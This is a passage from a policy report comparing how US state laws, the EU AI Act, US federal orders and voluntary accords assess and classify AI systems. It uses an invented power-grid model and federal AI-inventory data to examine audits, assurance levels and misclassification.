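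According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), the idea behind the law is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence when AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good detailed rules. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That seems right, because officials who see only a company's account of its tests can check whether that account is complete and consistent, but cannot easily tell whether it is true.

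The blackout would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, despite the four deaths. The law's list includes theft of a model, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk, but not an ordinary bad decision on a power grid.

New York's amended RAISE Act requires much the same from January 2027, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they have followed their own frameworks.

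### Following a framework and having a safe model

A developer can pass an audit of this kind with a dangerous model. Suppose the developer commits in its framework to test each model on 3,000 simulated tasks and to release it only if it takes a dangerous action in fewer than 1% of them. The new model does so in 20 tasks, or about 0.7%. The auditor confirms that the developer ran the tests, counted correctly and applied its rule. But if the model makes 500 switching decisions a day and errs at the same rate, it will make about three dangerous ones every day.

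A company whose model was well suited to running a power grid would still fail that part of the audit if it took 45 days to review its framework after promising to do so within 30.

Assessing whether the model is safe requires asking whether the 1% limit is low enough, whether the 3,000 tasks resemble real use, and whether the company should have tested something else. The answers depend on how people use the model.

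An auditor can determine from a company's records whether it complied, without having to resolve scientific disputes about what makes a model safe. The audit can also catch a developer that quietly skips its own tests to meet a release date, which may be a more common failing than a badly designed test.

The main weakness of the Illinois audit is that developers can pass more easily by promising less. For example, a promise to run 300 tests is easier to meet than a promise to run 3,000. The state laws limit this by requiring frameworks to cover certain topics and to be public, so that critics can criticize weak ones. But a weak promise is still legal if it covers the required topics. The audit looks worthwhile as a check on developers' honesty and discipline, but a grid operator should not treat a clean report as evidence that the model can run a grid.

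### EU duties for the model and for the grid system

In Europe, the invented system would fall into two categories, each with duties for a different company. The model has systemic risk, so its developer has to assess it. The grid system built around the model is high-risk because it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, so the firm that builds it has to assess it separately.

The developer's duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The Code also calls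 for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched properly and found no one qualified.

The Commission can investigate a model in much more depth than California's officials can. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts, and examine the model through its interface or source code. It can also restrict or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer in the example, 3% would be $900 million.

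The rules for the grid system do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as electricity supply. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the rules apply from August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives firms some reason to sell early.

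Once the rules apply, the firm will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also be appropriately accurate and secure against cyberattacks. But the firm can judge for itself whether it has met these requirements. The AI Act requires an outside body to check some biometric systems, and products that already needed such a check, but not AI that controls a power grid. National authorities can examine the firm's records afterwards and order it to withdraw the system.

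This arrangement seems backwards for the blackout. Outside evaluators may examine whether the model could help build a weapon, but nobody outside the firm has to check that the system can switch power lines safely before it is used. The defence is that high-risk systems far outnumber frontier models, and there are too few qualified assessors to examine them all. That is a good reason not to inspect every small employer that screens job applications with AI, but a weaker reason not to inspect a system that can cut off power to two million people.

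After December 2027, the firm would have to report the four deaths to a national authority, normally within 10 days. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure would probably not apply, because engineers restored the power. The model's developer might also have to send a report.

### Voluntary testing by the US government

The federal government also examines some frontier models before release, but only if the developers agree. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements that give it early access to several leading developers' models, according to the consultancy EY.

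In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which extends this approach. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that, under the order, the government asks developers for about a month of access before release. An earlier draft, which the White House dropped after industry complaints, set this period at 90 days. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order creates no licensing or approval requirement.

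Officials presented the resulting framework to the main AI companies at a White House meeting in early August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has kept the document private and that this has annoyed smaller developers. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that many details of the process remain confidential.

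There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, because a published test could teach attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Those reasons do not obviously apply to the framework's basic terms, such as what happens when a model does badly. Without knowing those terms, a grid operator who hears that a model went through the process cannot tell what that means.

The tests would also address a different danger from the one posed by the model in the example. They measure whether a model could attack a power grid, but a model unable to do this could still disconnect the wrong lines in a storm.

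### The order and the accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed another executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order concerns terminology and is separate from the safety agreement that the heads of several AI companies signed with him the same day. It makes "super intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

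A change of name does not require any assessment, but the definition could matter if a future law attaches duties to the term. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban "superintelligence", while under the order, agencies might use nearly the same word for a spam filter, so a future law would have to specify which meaning applies.

The agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does concern assessment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The two-page text says that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

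- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company acts on them

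The external auditor checks whether controls work as well as whether the company complies with its framework, because a company can apply a control exactly as promised and the control can still fail. But the auditor examines controls that the company has chosen. If the company has no control aimed at bad switching decisions, an audit could find that every control works and miss the cause of the blackout.

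The accord has no legal force. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although, according to its text, governments may eventually turn the measures into law. Trump described it as morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, quoted in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. If the developer in the example had signed the accord and then ignored an auditor's warning about the grid, the accord itself would impose no penalty.

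People who audit technology companies have objected that the accord does too little to control auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole". Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and could profit from stricter rules, but their worry is still reasonable. If one firm offers a two-week audit for $200,000 and another offers a six-month audit for $3 million, a company that only needs a signature has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper one.

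### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let outsiders distinguish audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve.

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public access, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
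| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Greater confidence across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to check the company's honesty as well as its claims | Conclusions that rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

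Suppose the grid model's developer ran 15 rounds of safety tests and showed its auditor only the 12 that went well. An AAL-1 auditor who relied on the company's files might never learn about the other three. An AAL-2 auditor who could interview staff and compare the files with records of computer use would be more likely to find them. Only an AAL-4 audit, which nobody yet knows how to carry out, could rule out a serious attempt to hide them.

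Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels. This could include the model's internals, its training process, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. Developers worry about leaks, so the paper suggests showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that can change daily. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped being true. If an auditor approved the grid model in March and the developer retrained it in April, the operator could no longer rely on the March result. Under a purely annual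 audit, the operator might keep relying on that result for another eleven months.

To address the complaint about careless auditors, the paper also recommends standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor; waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms; and an "auditor of auditors" that could take away an audit firm's accreditation. This body would resemble the one that has overseen the accountants of US public companies since the scandals of the early 2000s.

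### Where the existing rules fall on the scale

The placements in the next table are this report's estimates, not Brundage and colleagues'. They are rough because the scale measures outside audits of AI developers, and several of these rules do not require such audits.

| Rules | Who assesses | What they can see | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 and M-25-21 | The agency's own staff | The agency's tests and whatever the vendor shares | Below AAL-1 |
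| California and New York | The developer | Everything, but outsiders get mostly summaries and incident reports | Below AAL-1 |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An independent auditor | Presumably the records needed to check compliance | About AAL-1, on a narrow question |
| EU, systemic risk | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The model, and potentially its source code if the Commission investigates | AAL-1, or nearer AAL-2 in an investigation |
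| EU, high-risk grid systems, from December 2027 | The firm that builds the system | Its own records and tests | Below AAL-1 |
| Voluntary US testing | Government agencies | The model before release | About AAL-1, mainly for hacking |
| September 2026 accord | An external auditor | Not specified | Anything up to AAL-2 |

The Illinois entry is the most debatable. As at AAL-2, the auditor examines a company's conduct and not just one model, but answers a narrower question than Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors to verify a company's claims and also judge its systems against regulations and industry best practice. An Illinois auditor with generous access could learn enough to do both, but would only have to report on the company's claims.

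Even an AAL-2 audit would cover only the developer's models, security and decisions. The blackout also depended on factors the grid operators controlled, such as whether their staff could override the model and whether anyone had tested it on a storm. M-25-21 and the EU's high-risk rules cover those factors, but neither requires an outside assessor. To assess the whole system, a regulator would have to combine the two kinds of check and require the developer to share what it knows with the operator.

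## When a system is put in the wrong category

All of these rules depend on someone first deciding a system's category. Critics can object that this is circular, because the category determines how closely assessors examine a system, but they may have to examine it closely to find out its category. If an agency wrongly recorded the grid model as office software, nobody would run the simulated storms that could reveal the mistake.

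The usual response is to assess systems in stages, starting with a quick screen based on known facts, such as what a system controls, followed by a closer assessment of any it flags. NASA says it did something similar with its own AI, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. It first flagged three uses as potentially high-impact, then decided after a fuller assessment that they did not meet the criteria.

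The deeper assessment can clear harmless systems that the initial screen flags by mistake, but it can't catch dangerous systems that the screen passes, because assessors never examine them. Suppose an agency has 1,000 AI systems, 50 of them dangerous, and its screen flags 45 of the dangerous ones and 95 of the harmless ones. Assessors examine those 140 and clear the 95 harmless ones, but five dangerous systems remain among the 860 that nobody looks at again. If assessors also examined 86 of the 860 at random, they would have about a 41% chance of picking at least one of the five, and could then find out why the screen had missed it.

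A screen can miss a system that was never submitted or was badly described. It can also miss a danger that has little to do with the facts it uses, and screening by training compute has this weakness. The US federal record has examples of both unsubmitted and badly described systems.

### What the federal inventory can show

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 uses, of which agencies classified 445 as high-impact. Agencies listed another 110 separately because these uses have a purpose on OMB's list, and so are presumed high-impact, but officials decided they were not. These figures come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file. The table uses the register's counts for six of the 41 agencies.

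| Agency | All uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |
| All 41 agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12% |

The counts don't show whether agencies chose the right labels. NASA says most of its AI is still in research, which plausibly explains its low share. The low share at Health and Human Services (HHS) is more surprising because OMB's list includes many medical uses. HHS did not answer questions about it, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. But a health department may also have hundreds of harmless office tools, so the low share doesn't prove that HHS's decisions were wrong, though it is a reason to check them.

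The counts don't show how many dangerous systems the government runs, either. "High-impact" covers threats to rights as well as to safety, and only 1,040 of the 3,611 uses were fully deployed. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* also exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic research.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the uses that had been labeled rights- or safety-impacting, agencies relabeled 175 as high-impact and left 32 with no special label. That is four times the number that gained a label, which was eight. The 32 included machine learning that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first, where ranking a threat too low could lead to deaths. The definition changed between the two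 inventories, so a lost label doesn't prove that either classification was a mistake.

Even a correct label does not guarantee an assessment. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, but OMB requires that answer only for fully deployed uses, so a missing answer does not necessarily mean an agency failed to meet the requirement.

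### The argument over "a principal basis"

Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) relied heavily on this reason. In January 2026 it listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir software tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records. DHS said ELITE's outputs were "limited to normalized address data" and were not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.

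DHS gave a similar reason for its surveillance towers, which scan the border and alert agents when they detect a person. The department said the AI only signals "the presence of an item it was trained to detect". In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) replies that agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

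Froude seems right about the towers. An agent can check an alert by looking at the picture, but nobody checks the people the tower fails to flag. If the tower misclassified someone collapsing from heat as an animal, no human decision would follow. Froude also argues more broadly that people cannot "unsee" an AI output, so it always becomes part of the basis for what they do next. That may be true, but part of the basis for a decision need not be a principal basis. If it were, almost any tool an official consulted before an important decision would be high-impact.

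The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, offered a more careful test in August 2026. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, its director, Kupor (2026), tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. As under M-24-10, a human signature alone does not keep a use out of the category. Suppose an AI tool summarises an applicant's résumé and points to the relevant lines. If an official reads the whole file and justifies the decision from it, the summary is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials simply approve what the tool recommends, its output is a principal basis, and the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

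Hiring is mainly a matter of rights, but the same test would apply to a dam or a hospital. The test has a practical weakness, because an official who reads every file saves little time by using the tool and so has a reason to stop reading. Kupor partly addresses this by telling agencies to revisit a decision if audits show that the review is not working as documented. An agency could check the review by putting deliberate errors into 100 summaries and counting how many the officials catch.

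Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, welcomes the clearer instructions but argues in Alder (2026), *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, that a tool can strongly affect who gets a job without being subject to the safeguards. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. But that test would also cover many tools that hardly matter.

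OPM is mainly concerned about systems being labeled high-impact when they shouldn't be. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, writes that agencies were too cautious and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, and applicants may take another job while they wait. Starr adds that an employee who tries a new tool risks being blamed, while other people get most of the benefit.

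### Systems that go unlisted or change labels

The Small Business Administration (SBA) did not list a pilot project to detect fraud in pandemic loans in its inventory. According to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026), the agency's inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. SBA managers said it did not qualify, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency later accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

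The pilot put borrowers' money and reputations at risk more than anyone's safety, but screening would also miss an unlisted system that controlled a pump. Even a carefully worded category doesn't help if the people who apply it never hear of the system. Nobody raised the problem until an outsider with access to the agency's staff and records did.

An AI system's category can depend on how the agency describes it. In 2024, HHS listed a tool for handling reports about the welfare of children released from its care as safety-impacting. The tool was to recommend which reports staff should read first. A very similar entry in the 2025 inventory mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and HHS decided that this use was not high-impact. The new label may be right if the tool no longer ranks reports, since children's safety would no longer depend on the ranking, but if only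 the description changed, the danger is the same as before. FedScoop could not tell from the inventory which had happened.

DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes of label:

- A mobile identity tool for travellers lost its high-impact label. DHS gave no reason and deleted the information about safeguards.
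- A visa database with facial recognition also lost the label. DHS explained that it works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision.
- A screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration gained the label.
- A tool that reads licence plates kept the label but went back to being a "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. That status can exempt it from the minimum practices.

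DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment. It may have had good reasons for every change, but outsiders can evaluate only the reasons it gave. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accuse the department of failing to meet even the administration's minimal standards. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), however, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the January version contained the required information. But an inventory can contain all the required information and still misclassify a system. In 2024 GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in an earlier DHS inventory was not AI.

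### What each error costs

An invented example shows how to compare the two errors. Two systems could each cause a loss of $1 billion, with a yearly chance of 0.1% for the first and 1% for the second. Each system changes often enough to need a new assessment every year. A deeper assessment would cost $2 million a year for each system and avert 30% of its expected loss.

| Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Loss averted | Cost of assessment | Net result |
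|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 million | $300,000 | $2 million | $1.7 million wasted |
| 1% | $10 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million gained |

Wrongly including the first system wastes $1.7 million a year, while wrongly leaving out the second gives up a gain of $1 million, so wrong inclusion is the more expensive mistake on these numbers. Extra assessment can also do harm, because money and experts used on the first system are not available for the second.

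The comparison changes as the possible harm grows. If the loss would be $10 billion, assessing the first system is worth $3 million a year, so including it is no longer an error. Excluding the second would give up a net gain of $28 million. A wrong inclusion wastes at most the $2 million spent on the assessment, plus the cost of any delay, while the cost of a wrong exclusion has no such limit. This is a good reason to lean towards inclusion for systems that could do enormous damage, but not for every system that could do some harm.

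The example also shows how much a screen is worth. Suppose a regulator knows that a system's yearly chance of causing the $1 billion loss is either 0.1% or 1%, and considers both equally likely. A deeper assessment would avert $1.65 million a year on average, less than its $2 million cost. A perfect screen would lead to an assessment only when the chance is 1%. That would happen half the time, with a net gain of $1 million each time, so the screen would be worth up to $500,000 a year. A real screen makes mistakes and is worth less, but it could still easily pay for itself if it takes only a few hours of an engineer's time.

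Delay can be the most harmful result of wrongly including a system in the category. The Coast Guard used a high-impact tool, since retired, to spot people in distress in the water. If a tool like that saved four lives a year, an unnecessary six-month wait would lead to about two deaths. But a tool that overlooks people could also lead to deaths, so the harm from delay is as much a reason to assess tools quickly as to keep categories narrow.

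### Who should classify a system

The developer knows most about what a model can do, but may not know that a customer has connected it to a power line. The customer knows about the power line but may never have seen the developer's tests. A regulator has less reason than either to prefer a convenient answer, but it could not study thousands of systems closely and would depend on what developers and customers told it.

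Federal agencies mostly do their own classification of the AI systems they want to use. Some have set up internal checks. The Department of Energy has a working group that wrote a checklist, and a committee at the Department of Transportation advises the chief AI officer on possible effects on safety and rights, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*.

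The rules give agencies a reason to classify a use as not high-impact. If an agency calls a use high-impact and wants to skip a safeguard, its chief AI officer has to justify a waiver, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. If the agency decides that the use isn't high-impact, an official only has to notify the chief AI officer in writing. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in autumn 2025 confirmed that an agency had granted a waiver. There could be innocent reasons for that, but an agency that doubts it can meet the requirements can more easily decide that the use isn't high-impact than seek a waiver.

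DHS has since also made waivers easier to use. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objects that they require no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

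The user should probably classify the system, with facts from the developer, and somebody outside the user's organisation should be able to overrule the result. The outsider would not have to review every classification and could focus on decisions to rebut a presumption or remove a label. There were only 110 rebuttals in 2025. Bowman told FedScoop that "a written justification is the minimum standard every downgrade should meet", and publishing it would take an agency very little effort.

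### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. If a category's duties cost $2 million a year, a developer saves the full amount whether its model is 1% or 90% below the threshold. A company that planned to train a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations could use slightly fewer and sell almost the same product.

This incentive is useful when a system has to become safer to leave the category. If the water company disconnects its AI from the pump and has an operator check every dose to avoid a costly assessment, the town is better off. The incentive does harm when somebody can get a system out of the category without reducing the danger, for example by rewriting a description or calling an established system a pilot. A category should therefore depend as far as possible on facts that are hard to change without also changing the risk, such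 as whether the AI can control the pump.

Regulators can also make the threshold less abrupt. If developers just below it still had to pay for a $200,000 check, they would save less by staying below. Another option is to let the regulator apply the stricter rules to a system that falls below the threshold but looks dangerous. That would discourage evasion, but honest developers would find it harder to predict which rules apply to them.

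### When a system changes

A correct classification can become wrong when the system or its use changes. Kupor's model wording for agencies commits them to revisit a decision after a "material change to the tool, criteria, workflow, or context". Kupor also treats a new purpose as a new use. If an agency analyses thousands of past hiring decisions to find delays and later uses the results to make a decision about one person, it has to classify that later use separately.

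Agencies may use models for new purposes more often as they share them. Under the DHS directive, the department is to share its AI models and code across the government. Bowman points out in Wilkinson's article that another office may use a model that passed review for one mission in a different mission, where the original analysis no longer applies. The second office could reasonably reuse the tests of the model itself, but it would need to reassess the consequences of the model's errors.

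It is hard to decide which modifications are material. A full assessment after every monthly update would be wasteful, but small changes add up. If each of ten updates raises the rate of dangerous errors by 5%, none looks important alone, but together they raise it by 63%. Assessors should therefore compare each new version with the last one they assessed in full, rather than with the previous month's version. They could automate this comparison with a small, fixed set of tests and do a deeper assessment once the total change passes a limit.

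Tests of the model will not reveal a change in how people use it. At the water plant, operators might question one suggested dose in 20 during the first year and one in 2,000 by the third. The AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking. If they have stopped, the AI controls the pump in practice, even though neither the software nor the job description has changed since the AI was classified as an adviser. The company could find out by occasionally showing operators a plainly wrong dose, with the pump disconnected, and seeing whether they object.
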